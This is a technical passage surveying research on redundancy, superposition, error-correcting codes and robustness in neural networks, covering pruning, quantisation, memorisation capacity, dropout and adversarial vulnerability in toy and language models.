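The choice of sources matters just as much. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that store patterns and repair a corrupted one by repeatedly updating their neurons. For each neuron, it measures the redundancy between two sources of information about the neuron's output: the input from other neurons and the neuron's correct value in the stored pattern. This redundancy was high until the network held about 0.14 patterns per neuron, then fell as recall failed.

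Blümel and colleagues measured redundancy by how well the input from other neurons agreed with the right answer, so more redundancy meant more accurate recall. Training the neurons to maximise it raised the capacity to 1.59 patterns per neuron. This result doesn't show that neurons duplicate each other, which one would expect to lower capacity.

### Reading a layer from random subsets

A more practical test for a whole layer is to read a feature from random subsets of its neurons and plot accuracy against subset size. If every neuron held a copy, the curve would level off almost immediately. If the neurons held independent pieces of evidence, the curve would rise gradually. In the parity scheme, accuracy would stay at chance until the subset included every neuron.

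Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) ran this test on image classifiers in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes weighted sums of the activations, on each subset. A random 10% of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet50's second-to-last layer gave 90% of the full layer's accuracy at sorting pictures into ten classes. For sorting pictures of flowers into 102 kinds, it took 80% of the neurons to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Different random subsets performed about equally well, so the information wasn't confined to a few neurons.

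Copied neurons could explain this result, but so could activity that varies mainly along fewer directions than the layer has neurons. If a layer's activity varies mainly along 100 directions, somewhat more than 100 neurons can usually capture it, even if no two neurons are alike. Once subsets exceeded about 20% of the layer, k random neurons did about as well as the k directions along which the activations vary most. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions with narrower layers, the effect faded, and with only eight neurons, a probe needed more than 90% of them.

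Measured redundancy also depends on the task. Naming one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits, and naming one of 102 flowers takes 6.7. A yes-or-no question takes only one bit, which may help explain why probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) could detect ungrammatical sentences from about ten well-chosen neurons, and why even very small random subsets carried some of the signal. Average accuracy can also hide uneven damage. As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons from the image classifiers, a few classes accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

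Training a new probe for every subset of neurons shows that the information is present, but the later layers of a network don't retrain when neurons fail. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), removing the directions estimated to represent a text's language sometimes reduced the accuracy of a probe trained beforehand almost to chance, while a newly trained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

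Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, avoided this problem by deleting random neurons from the last hidden layer of image classifiers and changing nothing else. With few neurons left, the classifiers performed badly, and each additional neuron helped a lot. Beyond a critical number of neurons, the gap between the error and the best achievable error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number kept. Averaging independent measurements reduces error at the same rate, so the researchers suspected that the layer held several noisy copies of the same content.

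Two further checks supported this. Subsets above the critical size could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise. In a network trained on ten classes of image, the last hidden layer had 512 neurons and the critical size was about 100, so the layer had room for about five copies.

Wide networks developed the copies only if training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training examples. The test is also easier to pass in the last layer, because deleting random neurons there lowers all the class scores by roughly the same proportion, so the correct class can still have the highest score. A deletion in an earlier layer could push the activations outside the range that later layers can handle.

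### Correlated neurons and the eigenspectrum

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for duplicates directly by calculating the correlation between every pair of the 9,984 neurons in BERT, an early language model. They then grouped correlated neurons and kept one at random from each group. Classifiers trained on the remaining 15% of neurons did as well on a range of language tasks as classifiers that used all of them.

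Most of the other 85% of neurons, which Dalvi and colleagues called redundant, probably weren't duplicates. The threshold behind that figure allowed neurons to be grouped with an average correlation as low as 0.3, and a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 to another predicts only 9% of its variance. The classifiers may simply not have needed those neurons. In a separate analysis of individual tasks, the researchers explicitly counted irrelevant neurons as redundant.

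Correlation can also miss redundancy. Two independent bits and their parity are uncorrelated in every pair, although any two of them determine the third. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, then tested each group by deletion.

Marshall and Kirchner compute the covariance matrix of the activations of all the neurons in a layer and list its eigenvalues, which are the variances along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. If the eigenvalues fall steeply, the activity varies mostly along a few directions, and they interpret this as redundancy. The table applies the idea to three neurons. The third row uses the three vectors from the earlier packet example, which are 120 degrees apart and whose coefficients always add to zero.

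| What the three neurons hold | Eigenvalues | Can lose any one? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values with equal variance | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| Three copies | 3, 0, 0 | yes |
| Three coefficients at 120 degrees | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | yes |
| Two random bits and their parity | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| Independent values with unequal variance | 100, 10, 1 | no |

The method detects copies and linear checks but misses the parity bit, because covariance only measures linear relationships. It also counts unequal variances as redundancy, although a direction with little variance may still carry a lot of information if the noise is low. By Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise, a direction with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000 carries 6.6 bits, and one with a thousandth of that variance and the same noise still carries 1.7.

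Eigenvalues in real networks often follow a rough power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^α. With α = −1, the hundredth is a hundredth of the first. In an image autoencoder, Marshall and Kirchner found exponents slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle and at or below −1 near the end. They concluded that the middle layers used the least redundant codes. In the language model GPT-2 XL, α stayed above −1 at every depth, which suggests less redundancy by this measure. The power law fits the autoencoder's last layers poorly, though, and the exponent comes only from the 10th to the 50th components. (Dropout steepened the spectrum.)

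### Removing weights

Pruning applies the removal test to weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier evidence that pruning can remove 30–50% of a language model's weights without retraining if it removes the smallest first. Performance collapses when pruning goes beyond a threshold.

Removing whole layers does more damage. In *PIP* (2025), removing three of the 24 layers in the language model OPT-1.3B raised its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 16.9 to 20.4. Removing five layers raised it to 38.7, and removing seven raised it to 98.9, even though the method tries to keep the most important layers.

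Retraining a model after removing parts of it can make the original look more redundant than it was. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed 30–50% of several language models, then trained what remained to turn texts into vectors, and performance fell only slightly. But the retraining could have replaced some of what was removed, and representing a text as a vector is a narrower task than generating one. The result is therefore better evidence of how large a model that task requires than of how much redundancy the original model contained.

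Pruning the smallest weights also doesn't test whether a network stores everything everywhere, because it keeps the weights most likely to matter. The clearest evidence against that idea is super weights, individual weights whose removal can multiply a language model's perplexity by thousands. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the known super weights in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%, so measuring only that accuracy would have greatly understated the damage.

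Zeroing super weights also caused a collapse in Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect, and the paper argues that super weights are therefore not universal. But those five models may have super weights that the search missed, because earlier researchers had found the known ones by tracing unusually large activations, which large weights don't necessarily cause.

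Removing a super weight makes a model lose far more knowledge than the weight could store, since a 16-bit weight holds at most 16 bits. The rest of the network may still hold the information but be unable to use it, much as an intact disk becomes unreadable if its motor fails. A model can therefore have many removable weights and still fail if it loses one particular weight.

### Lower precision

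Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which changes every weight slightly instead of deleting a few. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models usually perform well with 4-bit weights and often degrade broadly with 2-bit weights. At 3 bits, the damage depends heavily on the task, the model's size and the rounding method.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* that unused digits only partly explain why a network still works after its weights are rounded. Rounding the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.43 percentage points, although its most likely next token changed at about one position in ten. Rounding a randomly initialised version of the same model changed its weights by almost the same proportion, but the error in its final activations was 5.5 times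 larger than in the trained model.

In the trained model, the error each layer added tended to point against the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancelled. Over the first 48 of the 64 layers, this cancellation offset about half of the squared error the layers added. When Chen and colleagues removed the cancellation in layers 17 to 48, the final relative error nearly tripled. The model had therefore learned some protection against rounding, although nobody had trained it on rounded weights.

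Several studies have found that models become more fragile with longer training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that changes of equal size cause more forgetting in models with longer pre-training. This may be because training gradually fills the spare capacity, but other evidence complicates that explanation.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed the language model SmolLM3 through 11 trillion tokens of training. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose early, stayed fairly steady for most of training, and then jumped when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The researchers also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all of them had similar rounding errors after the learning rate came down. Sensitivity to rounding therefore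 doesn't directly measure how full a network is.

### Bits per parameter

A direct way to measure how much a network stores is to train it on data that contains a known number of bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birthdays and employers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained model reduced the number of bits needed to describe them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels.

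| Material | Condition | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Biographies | each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Biographies | rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| Biographies | rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| Random sequences | 16-bit training | 3.5 |
| Random sequences | 32-bit training | 3.8 |
| Random labels | standard fit | 0.78 |

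If a 16-bit weight stores 3.5 bits of information, the remaining 12.5 bits may be unused rather than backup copies. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight, storage rose by only 0.3 bits per weight, so most of the added precision was not used for memorisation.

Four bits per parameter are enough to hold the two bits of knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, but rounding doesn't re-encode the facts to fit. Rounding to 4 bits removed about two thirds of the facts stored in their models but hardly affected Qwen3-32B's benchmark scores. This may be because their models had learned nearly as much as they could, while a benchmark may test only a small part of what a model knows.

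These figures aren't upper limits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They trained one-layer models on each fact up to 40,000 times and found that the number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width.

That comparison doesn't necessarily rule out a fixed number of bits per parameter, because its parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which has a vector for every entity. In these experiments, the number of entities grew with the number of facts, N. If the width grows as log N, the table has on the order of N log N entries. Naming the correct answer to each of N questions also takes on the order of N log N bits, so storage per parameter could stay roughly constant when the table is counted.

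Ordinary performance measures can miss large losses of stored facts. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models on invented biographies while restricting most weights to three values. A model with 25 million parameters stored 9% as much as its 16-bit counterpart, although its perplexity was only 58% higher. The models had stored far more at an earlier point in training, then lost it mainly because the learning rate stayed too long in a harmful range. With a different learning-rate schedule, the 25-million-parameter model stored 2.7 times as much at the same precision, so its original low score was due more to unstable training than to the limits of three-valued weights.

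## Networks that compress and add redundancy at once

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons while still using several neurons for each feature. Small networks have learned to do this in training, and experiments on them give some idea of the drawbacks.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 100 inputs, one layer of 50 ReLU neurons and 100 outputs. The target for each output was the ReLU of the matching input. Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average two were nonzero at once.

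One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so the obvious solution is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the other 50. The network learned this solution when trained to minimise the squared error. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error (the L4 loss), it handled all 100 features about equally well. Doubling an error multiplies its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16, so the L4 loss penalises ignoring a feature completely much more than making small errors on many. The solution that ignores half the features has about 28 times the L4 loss of the one the network found. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

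(This task has a history. As Borobia and colleagues recount, an earlier version also seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, until other researchers argued that it was mostly exploiting a term that mixed the inputs. That term came from a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed.)

The weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two clear groups. Most are close to −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. The large weights connect each feature to a set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The layer therefore has twice as many features as neurons, even though it uses several neurons for each feature.

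To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. The largest output was always the one for the second feature, so which neurons are active matters much more than their exact activation strengths.

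Apart from the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network. One is the weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword, another is its weight to all other neurons, and the third scales the decoder, which is otherwise close to the matrix that best undoes the encoder. A network built from the learned codewords and these three numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. Artificial codewords of five neurons each worked about as well as the learned ones, at 1.12 times the trained loss, if every neuron served the same number of features and the researchers had rearranged the codewords to overlap as little as possible. Random codewords without this rearrangement gave 1.90 times the trained loss.

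Sharing neurons between features makes a network's outputs less accurate. The network limits interference between the features by making every output too small, so a positive input of 1 comes out as about 0.81. Training with squared error produced 50 exact outputs rather than 100 slightly wrong ones, so whether sharing is worth the lost accuracy depends on how error is measured.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report no experiment in which they deleted neurons, so nobody yet knows how much damage this network tolerates. The codewords allow a rough guess. If a feature's 5.5 neurons contribute equally to its output, deleting one would lower the output from 0.81 to about 0.66 for that feature and about ten others. The combined loss would be about two features' worth of output. In the solution with one neuron per feature, the same deletion would eliminate one feature and leave the other 49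 unchanged. Whether sharing neurons is an improvement depends on whether later layers can still use the weaker signals.

### How much damage could such a code survive?

An idealised version is easier to analyse. Suppose 50 neurons are either on or off, and 100 features have codewords of five neurons each, with no two codewords sharing more than one neuron. (This is possible. A standard combinatorial design provides 99 such codewords on 45 neurons, and the five neurons left over form the last one.)

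Two codewords that share one neuron each have four neurons the other lacks, so changing one into the other takes at least eight flips. If exactly one feature is active, a decoder that picks the nearest codeword can therefore correct any three errors. For example, if two of the feature's neurons turn off and an unrelated neuron turns on, the pattern is three flips from the right codeword and at least five from every other. If the decoder knows which neurons have failed, it can still identify the feature when any seven fail.

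The layer can have this much protection, even with twice as many features as neurons, because the message is short. Naming one of 100 features takes 6.6 bits, and 50 on/off neurons could carry 50 bits. Seven neurons would be enough to give each feature its own pattern, but then flipping a single neuron could turn one feature into another.

The protection shrinks as more features become active together. Suppose a neuron is on whenever at least one active feature uses it. To tell apart two sets of features that differ in only one member, the decoder can use only neurons that the other active features don't already turn on. Each additional feature can turn on one neuron from each of the two codewords being compared, which reduces the guaranteed difference by two.

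| Active features | Bits to name them | Guaranteed difference between patterns | Errors always corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 0 | 0 |

With five active features, two different sets might produce the same pattern even without damage, even though the message would fill only about half of the 50 bits. These are worst cases, and most sets of five would be easier to tell apart. But the table applies only when the decoder is given the number of active features. Otherwise, it must also distinguish one active feature from that feature plus a second, and those patterns may differ in only four neurons. With one feature active, it is then guaranteed to correct only one error.

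The trained network's loads are light by this standard. About one positive input is active at a time, and five or more are active together on only about 3 inputs in 1,000. But its decoder is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations instead of finding the nearest codeword, so an error in one neuron changes the outputs in proportion. A later layer would have to detect and correct damaged codewords to use the code's full margin.

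### Why computing with shared neurons needs noise removal

In a network with many layers, restoring damaged codewords is useful even if no neuron ever fails, because interference also damages them and each layer passes its errors on to the next.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* with a task called Universal AND. The network receives a list of features, each present or absent and only a few present at once, and has to work out for every pair whether both are present. A single ReLU neuron can do this for one pair by adding the two features and subtracting 1. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so using a separate neuron for each pair soon becomes impractical. As *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains, sparsity lets a network reuse weights for unrelated pairs.

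In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To find out whether features A and B are both present, the decoder averages all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 100 such neurons. If A and B are present, all 100 respond, and the average is at least 1. If A is present without B, the average should be 0. But if a third feature, C, is also present and five of the 100 neurons read it, those five respond to A and C, and the average is 0.05.

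An error of 0.05 does no harm if the answer is only needed once. But if the next layer uses the answer as an input, errors from many inputs can combine. If each layer tripled the error, it would reach 0.15, 0.45 and then 1.35, at which point an absent feature would look present. Hänni and colleagues note that the error in a simple stack of these layers could grow exponentially.

To fix this, they put an error-correction layer after every computing layer. Since each feature should be either 0 or 1, a nonlinear layer can move 0.05 closer to 0 and 0.95 closer to 1. A linear layer can't do this, because shrinking the error would shrink the signal by the same factor. The correction also has to come early, because their proof requires the incoming error to be small and a value of 0.5 could equally have started as a 0 or a 1.

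Correction doubles the number of layers and limits how many features the network can handle. In Borobia and colleagues' construction, a single layer of m neurons can work with about m² features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but a deep network of the same width can work with only about m^1.5. For 10,000 neurons, that is 100 million features versus one million, though the omitted factors are too large for either number to be a prediction. The researchers attribute the lower figure to how much error the correction step can tolerate.

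*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a different construction that eliminates the error at each layer, which also allows any number of layers. Both results concern hand-designed networks whose features are either present or absent. They show that deep computation with shared neurons is possible and that these designs need to keep removing noise. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do the same.

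### Codes that shrink as features are added

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for such codes in small networks trained on logical formulas. Suppose the network has to detect when inputs 3 and 11 are both on. Under their proposal, feature channel coding, it gives both inputs positive weights to the same set of neurons. This set is the feature's code, and each neuron in it computes the AND independently. Other features use some of the same neurons, but two inputs that don't form a feature together share only a few, so they produce a weaker response.

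One of Adler and colleagues' networks had 16 neurons and had to detect eight pairs of inputs. Eight neurons would have been enough to give each pair its own, but the network used six for inputs 3 and 11 and four or five for some other pairs. These groups overlapped a lot, and one neuron responded to four different pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are so many more of them than codes without overlap. If so, this kind of redundancy can appear without noise or damage during training to encourage it.

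The researchers then kept the width fixed and made the formula longer. Each formula was true if any one of its clauses was true, and each clause was an AND of four of the 32 inputs. With 64 neurons and four clauses, the network used about 14 neurons to detect each clause. It used fewer neurons per clause as the number of clauses grew.

A simple count predicts how far the number of neurons per clause must fall as clauses are added. In a network with 32 neurons, about half have positive weights to the output, so about 16 can detect true clauses. About half of each neuron's 32 input weights are positive, because a neuron that responded to every input couldn't tell one clause from another. That leaves 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights. A neuron needs four of them to help detect a clause, so the network can make about 64 assignments of a neuron to a clause. That allows two neurons per clause with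 32 clauses, but only one with 64.

The trained networks came very close to these limits at 32 and 64 clauses. At all three widths that Adler and colleagues tested, errors began to build up when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per clause. The researchers found no sign that the networks had another method to use instead.

This is direct evidence that, when the width is fixed, representing more features leaves less room for redundancy. However, errors began at about the point where clauses outnumbered neurons, so these networks could not accurately represent many more features than they had neurons. Formulas with two inputs per clause allowed far more clauses because their codes could overlap more. The errors were also measured only on undamaged networks. The extra neurons helped separate one clause from another, but a deletion experiment is needed to measure how much protection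 they would offer if some of them failed.

### Looking for error correction in language models

Researchers can't list the codewords of a large language model, but they can disturb its activations and see whether the later layers undo the disturbance. Small disturbances often have almost no effect on the final layers. Each ordinary activation sits in a region, called an activation plateau, where the output hardly changes. Hänni and colleagues regarded plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence of error correction. The evidence is weak because a model could be insensitive to small changes for many other reasons.

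*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a more specific test. A layer that removes interference has to suppress weak mixtures of many features while letting real features through. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along a single feature's direction than to an equally strong push along a mixture of two.

The test needs directions that are likely to be features. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the differences between their activations. They did this for 33 properties, including gender, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Then they followed these steps:

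1. Take the model's activations at an early layer and rotate them towards one of the directions, without changing their length.
2. Measure how much the activations change near the end of the model.
3. Find the smallest rotation that produces a change above a set threshold. This is where the plateau ends.
4. Repeat with a second direction, and then with mixtures of the two in various proportions.

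If A and B are the pushes that end the plateau along each direction alone, and a and b are the amounts of each in a mixture that just ends it, the researchers fit the results with

(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

If p = 2, only the size of the push matters. If p is larger, a push along a mixture of the two directions has to be larger than a push along either one alone. For very large p, each direction has its own threshold, and a push along an equal mixture has to be 41% larger.

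The table gives the results for the language model Gemma-2-9B. The last column converts each median p into the extra push an equal mixture needs.

| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from pairs of sentences | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| Latents from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
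| Main directions of variation | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |

The fifth row is the most demanding control, because the researchers built its directions like the concept directions, but from texts unrelated to each other. The average p for concept directions also stayed above 2 in five other models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Yi-1.5-9B, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold and the measure of change.

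The effect is consistent but small. True features might show a larger effect, because the concept directions are only estimates. In a toy network with 4 to 16 known features per neuron, the true directions gave a p of 3 to 3.4. When the researchers tilted the directions until their cosine similarity with the true ones was about 0.8, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for concepts in language models.

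If a network with more features than dimensions corrects errors, p should be above 2. With p = 2, a model can't have more independent sensitivities than dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of features. But the result doesn't prove that the models correct errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could be general robustness that training produces for other reasons. The later layers might also move unusual activations back towards the range they normally handle, without treating features as fixed directions.

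A high p doesn't show that a direction is a feature either. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The test also gives little information about damage, because a layer that passes real features on will also pass on an error that looks like one.

### Two findings about dropout

Dropout randomly disables neurons during training, so it should affect the balance between compression and redundancy. Two studies of its effects seem at first to disagree. Marshall and Kirchner predicted that dropout would push networks towards redundant codes, and their measurements fit that prediction. As they increased dropout in an image autoencoder, random weighted sums of a layer's neurons explained more of the variation in the input, as we would expect if each part of the layer held more of the same information.

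*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that dropout reduced the effective number of features in networks trained on the parity task. The networks had 16 to 128 hidden neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 90%. The effective number of features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to half, and fell most sharply in the narrowest networks. If redundancy means spreading features over more neurons, and spreading features means more superposition, the number should have risen.

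The second step in that reasoning is wrong, because spreading one feature over more neurons doesn't create more features. A sparse autoencoder can represent a feature with one latent whether the feature uses one neuron or eleven, so the feature count doesn't go up. It can easily go down, because the feature now takes up room that others could have used.

In the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, each neuron serves about 11 features, so each feature uses about 5.5 neurons on average. If dropout doubled this redundancy to 11 neurons per feature, and each neuron could still serve only about 11 features, the network would have room for only 50 features, half as many as before.

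*Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes much the same explanation, and the weaker effect in wide networks supports it, since they have more spare capacity. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks learned less. With 90% dropout, a layer of 16 neurons has on average fewer than two working at a time. The two studies also used different networks and tasks. A better test would count the features in one set of networks, then delete neurons from the same networks to see whether the remaining features have become harder to destroy.

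Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, had a similar effect in toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models dropped more features than normally trained ones at every sparsity level tested. This is also consistent with a trade-off between how many features a network stores and how well it protects them, but the lower count alone doesn't show how the network used the freed capacity.

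### Exponentially many states and reliable correction

A network can have a great many states without being fragile. In *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes*, Chaudhuri and Fiete (2019) designed a network that corrects errors in a constant fraction of its input neurons, even though its number of stable states grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

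The network is related to the Hopfield network and updates its neurons one at a time until it reaches a stable state. A layer of input neurons holds the pattern, and many small groups of other neurons each check a few of the inputs. In the simplest version, a group accepts its inputs only if an even number of them are on.

When one input neuron is wrong, the check in every group connected to it is violated. The network then tends to flip neurons with more violated checks than satisfied ones. This works as long as wrong neurons rarely share a check, because two errors in the same group leave the number of active inputs even, so the check is still satisfied. Chaudhuri and Fiete connect the groups to the inputs in a sparse random graph, in which any small set of input neurons connects to many different groups. A graph with this property is called an expander.

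The network needs the right wiring to correct errors. When the researchers built the Hamming code into a network of this kind, its codewords were stable, but the network often failed to repair a single wrong bit because several flips would each reduce the number of violations and only one was correct. The code had enough redundancy to correct the error, but the network's updates were too simple to use it.

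The simulated networks had 95 checks for every 100 input neurons. Each check halves the number of allowed patterns, so a network with 1,000 input neurons has about 2^50 stable states, or a million billion. Adding another 20 input neurons, with their checks, doubles that number. In one run, a network with 500 input neurons started with 4% of them in the wrong state and settled into the nearest stable state. Networks correct nearly all errors when the fraction of wrong neurons is below a threshold and fail when it is above, and this threshold becomes sharper as the networks get larger.

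Protecting stored patterns from errors still reduces a network's capacity, even when the number of patterns it can store grows exponentially with its size. A thousand on/off neurons have 2^1000 possible patterns, and this network uses 2^50 of them, so it stores 50 bits where 1,000 would fit. Checking for errors also takes neurons. A group that checks six inputs can have up to 32 neurons, so the checking neurons can far outnumber the inputs.

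The stable states also can't be chosen freely, because they have to satisfy all the checks. A Hopfield network that must store arbitrary patterns can hold only about as many as it has neurons, and Chaudhuri and Fiete's design doesn't change that. They suggest using the stable states as labels instead, with the network assigning one to each pattern it needs to remember.

A trained layer has some of the same freedom, since training can adjust which neurons represent each feature. But the input determines which features are active together. In the idealised layer of 50 neurons, every codeword is at least eight flips from every other, yet two sets of five features may still produce the same pattern, and the layer can't exclude inputs that contain one of those sets.

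## Judging claims about robustness

A network can withstand one kind of disturbance and fail badly under another, so we can't test a claim that it is "robust" without knowing which kind is meant. The table lists five common kinds.

| Disturbance | What protects against it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost units (deleted neurons or weights) | Spare capacity that keeps patterns apart, and later layers that can read a damaged pattern | Delete units without retraining, both at random and most important first |
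| Random noise | Averaging over many neurons with independent errors | Add noise of increasing strength |
| Reduced precision | Patterns that stay distinct after rounding, or rounding errors that cancel | Round the weights and measure each task separately |
| Unusual combinations of active features | Little overlap even between features that rarely occur together, or a decoder that can separate them | Activate combinations missing from the training data |
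| Adversarial inputs (changed slightly to cause a mistake) | A weak response to every small change in the input, including the worst one | Search for the worst change with full access to the network |

A testable claim also needs a size for the disturbance and a definition of failure. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier on 10,000 pictures, keeping only those that it misclassified after adversarial changes. With random noise added instead, it classified 98% of them correctly. Random noise may therefore hardly affect the same pictures that an attacker can spoil.

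### Do spread-out features survive damage?

Suppose each neuron in a layer has a 5% chance of failing. If every feature has one neuron to itself, 95% of the features survive intact. If every feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, more than 99% of the features lose some of their signal, typically about 5% of it. How many remain usable depends on how much loss the next layer can tolerate.

| Neurons a feature can afford to lose | Features that survive |
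|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 12% |
| 5 of 100 | 62% |
| 9 of 100 | 97% |
| 15 of 100 | over 99.9% |

Spreading each feature across several neurons works better than using one neuron per feature only if a feature can tolerate losing at least nine neurons, nearly twice the average loss. If features can tolerate only smaller losses, spreading them causes many to be lost instead of a few being lost completely.

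The margin depends largely on how much else the layer stores. In the earlier example, a sum of 100 random vectors survived the deletion of half its elements, but a sum of 1,000 didn't. The margin also depends on how close together the patterns the next layer must distinguish are, and on whether that layer can adjust to a weaker signal.

The example also assumes that neurons fail randomly and independently, and that they contribute equally. All of these assumptions can be false in real networks. Some language models depend so heavily on one weight that deleting it ruins them, even though they tolerate the removal of a large share of their smallest weights. If all 100 neurons take their input from one earlier neuron, a fault in that neuron affects all of them at once.

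Knowing that a network's features are spread out isn't enough to conclude that it tolerates damage. The other facts needed for that conclusion are hard to establish in a large network, and it is usually easier to delete units and see what happens.

### How small overlaps help an attacker

The next inference is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Elhage and colleagues proposed that interference makes the readout for one feature respond slightly to every feature with an overlapping direction, so an attacker can shift the readout by changing all of those features at once.

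Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature's direction overlaps every other by about 0.2, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. An attacker can change the features by a total of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Without any overlap, the best attack would put the whole change into the target feature and move its readout by 1.

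With overlaps, the best attack changes the target by only 0.45 and each of the other 99 features by 0.09, up or down depending on the sign of the overlap. The readout then moves by

0.45 + 99 × 0.09 × 0.2 ≈ 2.2

About four fifths of this comes from the other features, even though each contributes less than 0.02. A random change of the same total size would typically move the readout by only about 0.22, because the contributions would mostly cancel. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference, but not the large sum an attacker can build up.

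In general, the best attack moves a linear readout by √(1 + the sum of the squared overlaps). If the directions all have length 1 and are evenly spread, this equals √(d/m), so the largest squared error an attack can cause is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

Measurements by Elhage and colleagues fit this calculation. They limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's size and calculated the best attack on each feature directly. As superposition formed in their toy models, vulnerability rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend the result to real networks because adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

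Gorton and Lewis (2025) made a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions at different levels of sparsity. Using the same kind of attack as Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability.

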